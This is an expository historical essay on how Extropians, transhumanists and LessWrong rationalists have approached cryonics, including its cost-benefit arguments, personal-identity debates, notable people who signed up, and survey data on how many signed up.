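Dynamic optimism gave Extropians another reason to act soon. They saw no rational support for an afterlife, so they had to pursue their hopes in this world. Max More also contrasted optimists, who act to solve their problems, with people of faith, who wait for God, the state or extraterrestrials to solve them. Cryonics only partly fits this idea of optimism. Arranging a contract is self-reliant, but the preserved person then depends completely on strangers to maintain the tank and eventually attempt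 a revival.

The Extropy Institute's list of frequently asked questions was more direct. David Krieger's answer on cryonics in Hibbert, Eder and colleagues' *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* calls being frozen "the second-worst thing that can happen to you", the worst being to die without being frozen.

Krieger borrowed his main argument from Merkle. People who sign up will live if cryonics works and will be dead if it doesn't, while people who do not sign up will be dead either way. On this reasoning, nobody loses anything by signing up. But the argument leaves out the price. If p is the chance of revival, V the value of the life that follows and C the cost, signing up pays only when

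p × V > C.

Merkle's table contains no estimate of p. Extropians expected a very long and much improved life, so they could set V extremely high and accept a small p. Robert Munafo, who keeps the excerpts online, added a note in 2010 comparing the argument to Pascal's wager, in which the prospect of heaven outweighs any doubt about God. The comparison is fair, although researchers can at least study what freezing does to a brain. The table also leaves out the possibility that a revived person's life would be worse than death.

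Krieger argued that p was not tiny because microscopes revealed mainly large cracks in frozen tissue. The sides of these cracks fitted together like a jigsaw puzzle, so he thought molecular machines should be able to mend them. But in the letters pages of Alcor's magazine in 1998, Hugh Hixon estimated that cracks would account for less than 1% of the repair work. Most of the work, he thought, would go into rebuilding nerve tracts and connections between cells after chemical breakdown had damaged them.

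### Names, handshakes and cryocrastination

McClellan met the Los Angeles Extropians in early 1995 and traced their outlook to three decades of ideas and fads, from the pop therapies of the 1970s to the digital optimism of the 1990s. Members greeted each other with "Upward and Outward!" and had a handshake in which two people linked hands and reached up together. One member, who called himself Jay Prime Positive, liked to end the handshake with a leap.

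Extropians commonly took new names, such as Max More, Mark Plus and Simon! D. Levy. More's girlfriend at the time, Nancie Clark, became Natasha Vita-More. A new name was meant to be a first step in changing oneself. Extropians also tended to call death "de-animation", which left open the possibility of reversing it.

Some members had found Extropianism through cryonics. Regina Pancake, who built props for science-fiction films and television, signed up for cryonics after a car crash shook her, and joined the Extropians later. McClellan wrote that many others had come the same way. The movement therefore attracted people who already wanted cryonics, as well as teaching members to want it.

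The writer Charles Platt thought cryonicists shared a temperament. In his 1998 column for Alcor's magazine, he described a typical recruit as an idealist who resents ageing and death, dislikes taking orders, feels undervalued by the world, and got his optimism about science from novels and popular magazines. The description would fit many of the Extropians McClellan met, but it is a caricature rather than a research finding, based on Platt's own experience and on people he knew.

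For those who joined, a cryonics contract was meant to be an ordinary part of life. Romana Machado, who worked on Apple's Newton handheld computer, wrote an essay called "Five Things You Can Do To Fight Entropy Now". She advised readers to look after their minds and bodies, plan their finances, learn to defend themselves and get a cryonics contract. She shared a house in Sunnyvale with Krieger and another Extropian.

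The Extropians also had a word, "cryocrastination", for intending to sign up for cryonics but never doing so. Rationalists later used it too, as in the LessWrong post *How to get cryocrastinators to actually sign up for cryonics*. Alcor already knew the problem well. In February 1991 it had 200 signed-up members and 572 associate members. The issue of *Cryonics* that gave these figures also carried an advertisement from Jim Stevenson, an Alcor member, seeking people who thought cryonics might work and did not believe in an afterlife but still had not signed up. He wanted to interview each of them by telephone for up to two hours.

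That issue also contains an account by Mike Darwin, a former president of Alcor, of a 22-year-old student with terminal cancer whom Darwin called Mark. Mark had read *Engines of Creation* and was active in his college's libertarian group, so he was much like the people who became Extropians, although Darwin did not call him one. He first visited Alcor about two years after reading the book.

Mark told Darwin that he needed no convincing. He raised about $25,000 of the $35,000 it would cost to have his head preserved. His fiancée and, at first, his mother wanted nothing to do with it. In December 1990 Darwin and another member went to his apartment and helped him complete the papers while he coughed up blood. Soon afterwards Mark got a place in a trial of experimental chemotherapy, and Alcor did not hear from him again.

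Darwin thought that some people see cryonics as a safety net under a tightrope, while others see each form they sign as proof that they are going to die. He believed Mark belonged to the second group. Darwin was guessing, and the missing money and the hostility of Mark's fiancée might explain his case just as well. But fear would also explain why healthy people with enough money delay, and the Extropian habit of treating a contract like a savings plan may have helped some of them.

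### How many Extropians signed up?

There is no known count of how many Extropians had signed up for cryonics. Krieger wrote that "many" had made arrangements. Dan Fabulich, a member of the mailing list, also wrote "many" in an April 1998 message that survives in a reply from another member, den Otter.

On 17 March 1999, *Who Will LIve?* (Badger 1999) summed up a discussion on the list about whether it was reasonable to support cryonics. Most of those who replied had been in favour, and several seemed to be signed up. Scott Badger had supported cryonics for more than a year but was only then signing up himself, having delayed mostly because of the expense. Three months earlier, he had analysed 517 responses to an internet survey in *An Exploratory Survey Examining the Familiarity with and Attitudes Toward Cryonic Preservation* (Badger 1998).

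Den Otter answered a few hours later that signing up was "a 'must'" for any serious Extropian, because it showed that a person was willing to pay for the philosophy. He accepted only poverty as an excuse, and pointed out that the cheapest preservations cost about $15,000. He proposed polling the list, but no result has been found.

*The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) cites polls of the list from February and March 2002 on other subjects. More than 80% of respondents were male, over half were under 30, and 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Young people can buy life insurance cheaply but have the least reason to hurry to sign up for cryonics, so these figures do not show whether the share signed up was high or low.

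The word "many" is also too vague to show what share of Extropians had signed up for cryonics. In 1995 the Extropy Institute had about 360 paying members, and another 500 or so people followed the mailing list. Thirty or forty contracts would have seemed a lot in a group of that size, especially to people who mostly heard from the members who liked to discuss cryonics. The real share could have been a twentieth or a third, either of which would be far higher than in the general population.

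### FM-2030

The futurist FM-2030, originally named Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, was a generation older than the Extropians. The son of an Iranian diplomat, he played basketball for Iran at the 1948 Olympics, then travelled around Europe before going to the United States for college. The Believer recounts that New York struck him as a city of the future because of its huge scale and activity at all hours.

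According to Vita-More, as reported by Hughes, FM-2030 was the first to use the word "transhuman", in 1966, while he was teaching at the New School for Social Research in New York. In a 1989 book he described transhumans as the earliest signs of a new kind of being, and said that many of them did not know they were transhuman. The Extropians changed this idea by defining a transhumanist as someone who consciously held a philosophy; owning the latest technology was not enough. FM-2030 had been a friend of Vita-More's since the early 1980s, and he later supported More and the Californian group.

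FM-2030 chose his name because he would turn 100 in 2030 and expected that by then people would be able to live indefinitely. He died of pancreatic cancer in New York on 8 July 2000, aged 69, and Alcor preserved him. More's phrase about interim measures was meant to cover people like him, who are confident that medicine will defeat ageing but die of something else first.

### Hal Finney

The Extropian Hal Finney was a programmer who worked on PGP, the encryption program that made private email available to the public. He and his wife Fran arranged their preservation with Alcor in the early 1990s. In 2000 he questioned Merkle's argument for cryonics, which compared a frozen brain to a coded message. He evidently did not need to be certain that the information would survive in order to sign up.

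In January 2009 Finney was among the first people to run the Bitcoin software. Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, sent him ten coins as a test, which was the first bitcoin transaction between two people. More has since written that Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin, but Finney denied that he was Nakamoto.

That August, doctors told him he had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In October he announced the diagnosis in a LessWrong post called "Dying Outside". He explained that the disease would gradually paralyse him but probably leave his mind intact, and that patients usually die when they can no longer breathe unaided. Most decline a ventilator. Finney hoped he would choose to live, and he wanted to keep writing software once he was paralysed.

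He did so for several years. By 2013 he was almost completely paralysed and breathing through a tube, but still programming, very slowly, with a device that followed his eyes. He died in Phoenix on 28 August 2014, aged 58. Alcor's team was nearby and could start at once. More, Alcor's president, announced the preservation the same day.

On the pattern view, Finney was a better candidate for cryonics than most people. ALS, unlike dementia, usually spares much of a patient's memory, and he died at a time and place for which Alcor could prepare. His case also shows that a consistent Extropian treated cryonics as a last resort. He first used every ordinary means of staying alive, including ones that most patients refuse.

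### Transhumanists outside the Extropian movement

Other transhumanists were generally friendly to cryonics but did not expect everyone to sign up. In "Transhumanist Values" (2005), Bostrom described it as something that some transhumanists arrange in the hope of living long enough to become posthuman. In *H+ and Religion* (2007), Hughes listed it with anti-ageing research under the value of saving lives. Econlib (2007) quoted a top-ten list of transhumanist technologies that included cryonics partly because people could already use it, unlike most of the others.

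The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members several times. More than 1,100 replied in 2004 and 2005, and Hughes used the answers to find ten statements that people could use to tell whether they were transhumanists. The association published its third survey in January 2008. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008), a hostile commentary, highlighted that 90% of respondents were male and that almost a third expected new technology to cause a worldwide social cataclysm by 2040. None of these published results includes the share who had signed up for cryonics.

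Most organized transhumanists had probably not signed up for cryonics, judging by membership totals. The association had more than 4,000 members by its Chicago conference in July 2007, according to Reason's *Freezing or Uploading?* (2007). Fight Aging!'s *More From Transvision 2007* quotes a figure of 850 for Alcor at the same time. Even if every Alcor member had also belonged to the association, nearly four-fifths of the association would have had no contract with Alcor. Some of those members may have used another provider, but many Alcor members were surely not in the association.

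Alcor still treated them as likely customers. Three of its members, including Merkle, gave the conference's evening session on cryonics. Shannon Vyff, who ran Alcor's information table, wrote about the experience for *Cryonics*.

A Dutch group called Transcedo tried to be both a transhumanist society and a cryonics service. In a letter that Alcor's magazine printed in 1998, its founders said that one of their main goals was a "first aid cryonics network" in the Netherlands. They hoped to pay for training and affordable equipment, and eventually to become an Alcor chapter. They also planned to write to every Dutch hospital to tell staff that some patients wanted cryonics, look for members among the staff, and ask whether they would help in an emergency.

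The plan made practical sense because a Dutch member who died suddenly would be an ocean away from Alcor's team, and volunteers could at least begin the cooling. Transcedo's founders also thought that people who learned about future technology would come to see cryonics as realistic, which is close to the strategy Drexler had recommended at Lake Tahoe.

### Reasons to keep cryonics and transhumanism apart

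Calls for a formal separation are hard to find, but people on both sides had reasons to want some distance. More had a philosophical reason. When he rewrote *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), he dropped biostasis from the passage on self-transformation and wrote that the document deliberately did not specify "particular beliefs, technologies, or conclusions". He was still a committed cryonicist. But a philosophy that depends on one procedure is weakened if the procedure fails, and a person can want to overcome human limits without thinking that today's preservation methods are any good.

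Other Extropians disliked the idea. In August 1999 Spike Jones told the list that he found cryonics "most distasteful" and would try anything, including a near-starvation diet, to live until he could upload without it. In a message preserved in one of More's replies, Jones recalled that Drexler had changed his mind by pointing out that the alternatives were cremation or being eaten by microbes. That was a response to Jones's disgust, but not to the hope of never needing cryonics. In the 2002 polls, the average respondent expected the next radical change in humanity's future in 2017, when most of the list would still have been under 45. For anyone who believed that, cryonics was mainly insurance against accidents and early illness.

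Hughes wrote in 2002 that the movement's image as an "elitist, kooky cult" could put off biotechnology and computer companies that might otherwise support it, and that some women had left the list because of its aggressive style of argument. He wanted transhumanists to drop their anarcho-capitalism but did not ask them to drop cryonics. A cryonics provider would have the same problem. A retired couple who want to be preserved have no reason to care about private law or life as a robot, and may be less willing to trust an organization that seems to require an interest in either.

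William Borucki, a reader of Alcor's magazine, objected to relying on future technology and asked in 1998 whether nanotechnology was "the god of cryonicists". He proposed storing patients just above the temperature at which tissue cracks, and testing methods of freezing and revival on hamsters, which already survive very low body temperatures. Success would give people a reason to believe in cryonics that did not depend on forecasts about molecular machines.

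Hixon replied that fifty years of experiments had shown how difficult reversible preservation was, and that researchers needed to understand the damage to single organs before trying whole animals. He added that different parts of one brain might need different storage temperatures. But he agreed with Borucki that it would be nice "to need less faith".

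## Which AI-risk thinkers signed up, and what reasons did they give?

At least five prominent writers on advanced AI have signed up for cryonics: Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for it on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. The other three worked together at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005 to study the biggest risks facing humanity.

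| Person | Provider | Signed up | To be preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | Alcor | 1995 | Head |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Cryonics Institute | Between May 2000 and December 2008 | Whole body |
| Nick Bostrom | Alcor | By June 2013 | Head |
| Anders Sandberg | Alcor | By June 2013 | Head |
| Stuart Armstrong | Cryonics Institute | By June 2013 | Whole body |

Hanson's sign-up date comes from a profile in *The Age of EM* (2017), an issue of Alcor's magazine named after his book on brain emulations. He learned about cryonics in Silicon Valley in the 1980s, while doing AI research, and took about ten years to join. He has long doubted that an AI could suddenly take over the world. During their late 2008 debate about how fast an AI could improve itself, he and Yudkowsky both paused to tell readers that they agreed about cryonics.

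The Sunday Times reported the news about the Oxford researchers, and Saul (2013) summarized it for The Independent in *Academics at Oxford University pay to be cryogenically preserved*. The researchers had taken out life insurance costing up to £45 a month. Armstrong paid £25, which he called "a lot cheaper than joining a gym". His wife was pregnant, and he planned to sign up the baby too, because he thought a world able to revive people would probably be a wonderful place.

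Sandberg admitted that life as a head would be limited, but hoped that by then someone could load his memories and personality onto a computer. In Voxweb's *A remedy against dying*, he calls dying peacefully in his sleep a nightmare, because nobody would be there to preserve him. He would prefer a slow illness that gave him time to book a ticket to Arizona. Bostrom gave no reason in Saul's report.

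### Yudkowsky before he signed up

In May 2000, after a fellow Extropian had died, people asked Yudkowsky why he had not signed up for cryonics. He was 20 and writing a plan for building a superhuman AI. In an email headed *Re: Eliezer doesn't want cryonics?*, he said he would rather spend the money on "seed AI", an AI that could improve itself. He reasoned that his life was in theory worth no more than anyone else's, so it hardly mattered when weighed against six billion others. He also believed that his work had a significant chance of saving billions of lives. But he did not tell anyone else to go without cryonics, and he objected when people moved from "I choose X" to "you should choose X".

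Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda died on 1 November 2004, aged 19. Nobody identified the body for three days, which ruled out cryonics. Yudkowsky (2004) announced the death to three transhumanist mailing lists in a letter that rejected every consolation his religious family had heard at the funeral. He wrote that about 150,000 people died every day, and that cryonics organizations had preserved about as many people in their entire history as died in one minute. He urged readers to stop putting off talking to their families about cryonics. He gave $1,800 to his own institute in Yehuda's memory, and suggested that anyone who disliked that choice support anti-ageing research instead.

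By December 2008 he had a contract with the Cryonics Institute. When he announced it, he did not give his brother's death as the reason.

### "You Only Live Twice"

Yudkowsky announced in *You Only Live Twice* (2008) that he had signed up. He argued that patients are not really dead when doctors give up on them, relying on Merkle's idea of information-theoretic death. To show how hard it is to destroy information, he compared the brain to a hard drive. He claimed that writing zeros over a file is not enough, because a specialist with the right microscope can tell which zeros used to be ones, and that the only safe method is to burn the drive. He wrote that filling people with cryoprotectant and cooling them in liquid nitrogen "is not a secure way to erase a person".

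One reader replied that the example was wrong because the microscope cannot show the order in which someone wrote the data, and scanning a single disk would take more than a year. Another wanted positive evidence that the brain stores what matters in a stable form. Someone later pointed to operations in which surgeons cool a patient deeply and stop the circulation. These patients' recovery is good evidence that a person can survive an interruption in brain activity. But they are cold only for minutes and are not frozen, so their recovery cannot show how much information survives cryonics.

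Yudkowsky also wanted to correct the belief that cryonics was only for the rich. He paid $300 a year, $120 for membership and $180 for life insurance. The policy was worth $250,000, five times what he thought the Cryonics Institute required. When he gave these figures at a meetup, a man who had been waiting until he could afford cryonics called the price ridiculous and said that his decision was now "overdetermined".

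The price was low partly because Yudkowsky was young. An insurer quoted $1,900 a year to another LessWrong member, a healthy 40-year-old man, for $200,000 of lifelong cover. Yudkowsky's premium was so much lower that he had probably bought a fixed-term policy, which can run out before old age, when he is most likely to need it.

The rest of the post makes an ethical case that signing up expresses a commitment to valuing human life consistently and at least a little hope for the future. He complained that one missing white girl gets more attention than mass murder in Rwanda. People once accepted slavery and the deaths of infants as normal, and he hoped they would also stop accepting death in general. He ended by asking his readers to live, unlike his brother, who had died.

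He therefore no longer regarded cryonics as a private choice. His objection from 2000 also largely no longer applied, since $300 a year would make little difference to an AI project.

### Pascal's wager

Like Munafo, critics compared the case for cryonics to Pascal's wager. They said that cryonicists were making Pascal's mistake, with a very long life in place of heaven.

Yudkowsky replied in a March 2009 post, "The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy". He argued that Pascal's wager fails because the chance that one particular religion is true is extremely small and because other possible gods might punish the same belief, not because the promised reward is so large. He thought cryonics had neither fault, since ordinary assumptions about brains and technology give it a reasonable chance of working, and no equally likely outcome punishes people for having signed up.

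This is a good reply for anyone who thinks cryonics has, say, a 5% chance of working, since people accept worse odds from experimental cancer treatments. It does not help someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion, because then only an enormous reward could justify the price. The argument therefore depends on the evidence about brains, freezing and institutions. His second point is also weaker than it looks, because a revived person might wake up somewhere terrible.

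### The gathering in Florida

In January 2010 Yudkowsky returned from a meeting in Florida, which he described in *Normal Cryonics* on LessWrong. Older cryonicists had paid for younger ones to travel there and meet them. He was used to conferences of transhumanists and libertarians, where nearly everyone was a man and an activist. At this meeting 34% were women, about a quarter worked with computers, another quarter worked in science, and some had brought children. Most of the younger people had signed up for cryonics because it seemed the obvious thing to do.

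He used the meeting to illustrate what he called a conformity reversal test. In his imagined world, everyone is routinely signed up, including everyone in your office, and you could save $300 a year by unticking a box. He thought hardly anyone would untick it and face their colleagues' stares. In his view, only the real world, where people go without cryonics, is unstable, because good arguments can persuade people to sign up but not to cancel.

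The test shows that the rarity of cryonics is weak evidence against it. But people rarely opt out of anything that everyone around them has, even if it doesn't work. If every employer provided astrology by default for $300 a year, many people would stay enrolled. So Yudkowsky still needed his earlier argument that cryonics has a reasonable chance of working.

He also wrote that parents who could afford cryonics for their children and did not buy it were "lousy", which offended some readers. He reasoned that parents accept a duty to protect their children, and that this matters more than restaurants or the cinema. How strongly that duty applies to cryonics depends on the chance that it works, and he gave no figure for that. A healthy child is also very unlikely to die in any one year, which should make the insurance cheap but also means that the family will probably not need it.

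### Hanson's calculation

In *We Agree* (2008), Hanson said he was sceptical of most medicine because people who get more of it don't seem to be healthier on average, but he made an exception for cryonics. He thought it more likely than not that freezing saves enough information for a brain emulation and that someone will eventually learn to make one. If so, most people who die today could have lived on.

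He gave the price calculation in *We Don't Have To Die* (2021). The cheaper of the two main providers charged $28,000, and he advised doubling this to cover other expenses. Economists often value a life at about $7 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Cryonics is therefore worth buying if its chance of success is above

(2 × $28,000) / $7,000,000 = 0.8%.

Hanson put the chance that cryonics works at 5% or more. On that estimate, buying it makes sense even for someone who values the future life at only a sixth of the usual amount.

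He thought the main danger was that the organization storing the body would fail, and that all the other risks together came to well under 50%. His 5% estimate is therefore pessimistic about organizations. If the other risks leave at least an even chance of success, an overall chance of 5% means that a provider could fail nine times in ten. The risk of organizational failure is one reason he likes chemical fixation. He also estimated that cryonics would be ten times cheaper and ten times more reliable with a million customers instead of a thousand.

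The $7 million figure is shaky because economists get such figures from what people accept or pay for small changes in the risk of dying soon, when the life at stake is one among their family and friends. A life that begins after a century in storage might be worth more to someone like Hanson and much less to others. The long delay is part of the attraction for Hanson, who told a journalist he was "just really terribly curious" when asked why he wanted such a life, according to The Week's *The last word*, a reprint of Kerry Howley's 2010 article about his marriage.

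He told Alcor's magazine that members should accept emulation as soon as it becomes possible, because waiting for a repaired body would prolong the risk of storage. He also expects many people to be working on pleasant bodies for emulations by then.

### Why interest so rarely becomes a contract

More than a tenth of Hanson's health economics students gave cryonics a high enough chance of working to justify buying it, but none of them bought it. In one poll, 31.5% of his online followers said they planned to sign up, but few have.

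In his 2024 newsletter, which Clark forwarded, Hanson estimated this gap. He reasoned that if 5% of the world's eight billion people would find cryonics sensible, and about 4,000 have signed up, there should be 10,000 times as many customers. His figures actually give 100,000 times as many. The 5% is also a guess based on his students and followers, and most people in the world could not afford even the cheaper provider.

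To find out what people doubted, he split success into eight steps and asked his followers to estimate the chance of each. They were most pessimistic about whether an organization would keep them frozen long enough (a median chance of 2.7%), then about whether freezing saves enough information (8.5%). These two steps alone reduce the chance of success to about 0.2%. The median estimate for the whole process was 0.063%, less than a tenth of what Hanson's price calculation requires. By that calculation, the typical respondent was right not to buy. The puzzle concerns the roughly 14% who put the chance above 5%.

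Hanson thinks these people are afraid of looking strange. About as many people pay similar sums to have their ashes sent into space, and their spouses do not seem to mind, but spouses have divorced people over cryonics. He infers that the money is not what bothers the spouses. Doctors could make cryonics respectable, but he thinks they also fear looking strange.

Hanson's wife, Peggy Jackson, is a hospice social worker who spends her days helping families accept that someone is dying. She told Howley that she could not see what was so good about her that she should live forever, and she regards her husband's plan as selfish. The couple keep separate bank accounts, partly so that she does not have to see his payments to Alcor. Hanson understood why she minded, and said cryonics can look like "buying a one-way ticket to a foreign land". Hughes, the transhumanist, told Howley that cryonics was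 a worthwhile experiment but that he had not joined because he valued his relationship with his wife.

Steve Harris, a doctor who had joined Alcor in 1987, blamed people's reluctance to sign up on the "creep factor". In a reply to *Normal Cryonics*, he wrote that signing up makes people think about their own death in physical detail, perhaps for days. He had dissected bodies for most of a year and still felt strong resistance to signing up himself. He also described a young man who won a free Alcor membership with an essay on why he wanted to be preserved, and then could not go through with it. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl first objected that the chance was not worth the expense. When a cryonics organization offered to preserve him free, he eventually admitted that he could not get past the creep factor.

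These are only two cases, but they are useful because neither man had to pay. Price and paperwork put other people off. One LessWrong member listed 16 steps, from finding out the prices to mailing the forms, and said the process could fail at any of them.

The philosopher Agnes Callard suggested another explanation to Hanson on their podcast, *Minds Almost Meeting*. She compared people facing death to a family that has searched for a missing relative for a year and finally accepted that the person is dead. If someone then suggests one more place to look, the family may be angry at having to hope again. Similarly, people spend their lives getting used to the idea that they will die in old age, so they want near-certainty before they give that up. Hanson objected that people already spend huge sums on treatment for 80-year-olds, with little result. Callard answered that such treatment fights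 one disease and leaves the patient mortal.

Callard's theory, unlike Hanson's, explains why families tolerate sending ashes into space, which is also eccentric. They may tolerate it because it involves accepting that the person has died.

### Would a copy be you?

In *We Agree*, Hanson challenged other bloggers to say why they disagreed. His colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, answered on Econlib in December 2008. Caplan put his chance of physical revival at less than one in a billion and wrote that a copy, "no matter how accurate, just doesn't count".

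Yudkowsky replied in the comments on 13 December, arguing from physics that particles of the same kind have no individual identity, just as the two 3s in 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 have no separate identities. He concluded that a person's identity cannot depend on having particular atoms. If someone made an exact duplicate of Caplan, he wrote, there would be "two originals" and no copy. He had also argued in *You Only Live Twice* that successful cryonics preserves whatever a night's sleep preserves.

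This refutes the idea that survival requires the same atoms, but Caplan's view does not depend on that idea. Another commenter pointed out that if someone copied Caplan while he was alive, he would know that the copy was not him. Why should it become him once he died? A defender of the pattern view can consistently answer that both men continue the earlier Caplan and then diverge, though this offers little comfort to the one about to die.

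Caplan recalled on Econlib in November 2009 that he had already had this argument with Hanson over lunch. Hanson multiplied the chances of the steps that cryonics needs, and Caplan was fairly willing to trust him on the science. They disagreed about what counted as success. Caplan asked whether Hanson would still be alive if someone uploaded him and then shot the original, and Hanson said he would merely have become smaller. Hanson thought that what counted as him was partly his own choice. Caplan replied that in that case he could identify with his writings and save himself the trouble of cryonics.

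Hanson later took a more modest position. In *We Don't Have To Die* he concedes that an emulation might not be exactly him, but says it could resemble him as closely as he resembles the person he was twenty years earlier. Someone who cares about that future person can reasonably pay for cryonics without settling the question of identity. Those who share Caplan's view have to rely on repair of the original brain, and in that case his figure of one in a billion looks overconfident. One commenter asked how Caplan could be so certain when many intelligent people disagreed.

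### Waking in a bad future

Several of Yudkowsky's readers were less afraid of death than of what might follow revival. One wrote that even a small chance of waking in a horrible world was reason enough not to sign up. The objection adds a term to the earlier condition for buying cryonics. If q is the chance of revival into a life worse than death, and H is how bad that life would be, signing up pays only when

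p × V − q × H > C.

Anyone who assigns V an enormous value because a good life might last thousands of years also has to consider that a bad one might last as long.

Hanson replied that q is tiny. He asked his followers how likely they would be to torture a revived ancient person in their power, and how likely they would be to torture an older person alive today. The answers were similar. Since societies prevent most such cruelty now, he expects future ones to do the same. Yudkowsky answered that people share responsibility for the future. If he thought people in the future would throw away lives they could easily save, he would try to change that.

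A society that revives people for their own sake would probably treat them well, but Hanson's forecast suggests that people might also be revived for their labor. He expects consenting cryonics patients to be a likely source of the first emulations, and most emulations to work for wages near subsistence. He thinks such lives would be worth living. A reader who disagrees has a reason to refuse emulation apart from the risk of torture.

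### Should the money go to charity?

Others continued to make Yudkowsky's argument of 2000 after he signed up. In the comments on *Normal Cryonics*, Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, half-jokingly offered to be a lifelong friend to anyone who would pay for his preservation, because his own budget went to reducing existential risk. That August, another LessWrong member posted "Against Cryonics & For Cost-Effective Charity".

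Hanson's figures show how strong the objection is. At $28,000 for a 5% chance, each expected revival costs $560,000. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its best charities can save a life for a few thousand dollars, so the same money might save more than a hundred people. A revived person would have to live for several thousand years to gain as many years of life as those people would. Hanson does hope to live that long, and on his home page he estimated that he was buying a better than 5% chance of "thousands of (subjective) years".

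Hanson also argues that each new customer makes cryonics cheaper and safer for everyone else. This is true, but one customer makes very little difference, and someone who mainly wanted that benefit could do more by recruiting others. Hanson does some recruiting himself, by offering an hour's conversation to anyone who has newly signed up. One LessWrong member took up the offer and warmly recommended it in *Robin Hanson's Cryonics Hour*.

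The better defence is that cryonics is personal spending. Few people give away everything they could, and nobody expects Armstrong's colleagues to justify their gym memberships as charity. This is an adequate reply to criticism of someone who spends $300 a year, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that signing up is an especially good way to help the world.

Sometimes, though, people have paid for a stranger's preservation. Kim Suozzi, a young American with brain cancer, asked online in 2012 for help paying for cryonics, and its supporters raised the money. She died in January 2013, aged 23, and Alcor preserved her brain. *A Dying Young Woman's Hope in Cryonics and a Future* (Harmon, 2015) describes how her boyfriend, Josh Schisler, had to alert the waiting team as her breathing failed and call the hospice nurses to pronounce her dead, knowing that any delay might harm her chances.

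The donors gained nothing for themselves, so their support for cryonics came from more than fear of their own deaths. They may not have chosen the best use of the money, however. Yudkowsky had complained that people care more about one young woman in the news than about thousands of distant deaths, and a critic could make the same complaint about the gifts to Suozzi.

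## How many rationalists signed up, and did they expect it to work?

Nobody counted the Extropians who signed up for cryonics, but LessWrong began surveying its readers in 2009, the year it opened. In the surveys up to 2014, between 2% and 4% of respondents said they had signed up. Most respondents did not expect cryonics to work, and the typical respondent gave it about a 10% chance.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who then wrote as Yvain, ran these surveys. *Survey results* (2009) covers the first, which had 166 respondents, nearly all men, with an average age of 27. Ninety-nine were considering cryonics but only three had signed up, even though the idea seemed to get overwhelming support whenever anyone mentioned it.

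The table also includes a 2021 survey of readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that Alexander started later. "Meaning to sign up" covers people who wanted cryonics or planned to get it but had not arranged it. It excludes those who said cryonics was unavailable where they lived. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Survey | Respondents | Signed up | Meaning to sign up | Median chance of revival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
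| LessWrong 2009 | 166 | 3 (1.8%) | Not asked separately | 10% |
| LessWrong 2011 | 1,090 | 47 (4.3%) | Not asked separately | 10% |
| LessWrong 2012 | 1,195 | 44 (3.7%) | 178 (15.0%) | 8% |
| LessWrong 2013 | 1,636 | 66 (4.0%) | 265 (16.2%) | 10% |
| LessWrong 2014 | 1,503 | 64 (4.3%) | 272 (18.1%) | 10% |
| LessWrong 2016 | 2,565 | 47 (1.8%) | — | — |
| Astral Codex Ten 2021 | 2,551 | 45 (1.8%) | 174 (6.8%) | 1% |
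| LessWrong 2023 | 558 | — | — | 5% to 30%, depending on interest |

The 2016 figures come from *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, published by the Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research on preserving brains. That year's survey covered a wider community, and the total of 2,565 probably includes people who skipped the cryonics question. Either could have lowered the share who had signed up, even if nobody cancelled a contract. LessWrong also ran surveys in 2017, 2020 and 2022, but none had more than about 300 respondents.

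Estimates varied widely around the median. According to *2014 Survey Results*, a quarter of respondents put the chance of revival at 2% or less and another quarter at 30% or more. A minority of optimists pulled the mean up to 22%.

People who believed in cryonics also tended to hold other beliefs common on the site. In 2014, belief in cryonics had a correlation of 0.48 with the expectation that anti-ageing drugs would let people alive at the time live past 1,000, and 0.22 with agreement with MIRI's mission (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People who shared MIRI's worries about AI were therefore somewhat more hopeful about cryonics, but one opinion was a poor predictor of the other.

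### What the probability question asked

By 2014 the survey question, as quoted in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*, was how likely an average person frozen today was to be restored to life, provided that no global catastrophe destroyed civilization first. The proviso matters because many readers thought such a catastrophe quite likely. In 2011 one respondent was almost certain that cryonics fundamentally works but answered about 3%, to allow for the end of civilization.

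The Astral Codex Ten survey had no such proviso, which may be one reason its median was only 1%. It also asked about separate steps. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that today's methods could, in an ideal case, preserve the necessary information, and a 5% chance that the chosen organization would keep the person preserved for long enough. Multiplying these gives 0.25%, already lower than the 1% median for the whole process.

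Hanson's followers, who also went through the process step by step, gave a median of 0.063%. Differences in who answered could explain part of the gap between this figure and LessWrong's 10%. People also seem to give higher figures when they judge cryonics as a whole than when they consider everything that could go wrong, so the 10% is better evidence of a general attitude than of a careful forecast.

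### Comparison with the general population

*Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) is based on 1,478 valid answers from American adults, collected in July 2020. Twenty percent were interested in signing up, and 47% had never thought about it. On LessWrong in 2014, by contrast, 4% had never thought about cryonics or didn't understand it, and 67% were at least considering it or had already signed up.

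Gillett and colleagues also asked people what they wanted to happen to their bodies after death. About 90 people (6%) chose cryonics, but 81% of them had done nothing about it. The other 17 or so had taken some step, possibly just by telling their families.

The sample was younger and poorer than the country as a whole. The researchers recruited through Craigslist advertisements that mentioned "brain freezing" and offered a chance to win a $100 gift card, so people who already had opinions about cryonics were probably more likely to answer. The researchers also worked for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in finding demand. *BPF's 2015 Attitudes About Brain Preservation Survey*, from the Brain Preservation Foundation, had a similar weakness, since its 298 online workers chose the task knowing what it was about.

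Actual sign-ups are a better comparison. The Brain Preservation Foundation calculated that respondents to the 2016 LessWrong survey were about 50,000 times as likely as people in general to have signed up for cryonics. It based this on 47 sign-ups among 2,565 respondents and about 2,500 among everyone on Earth.

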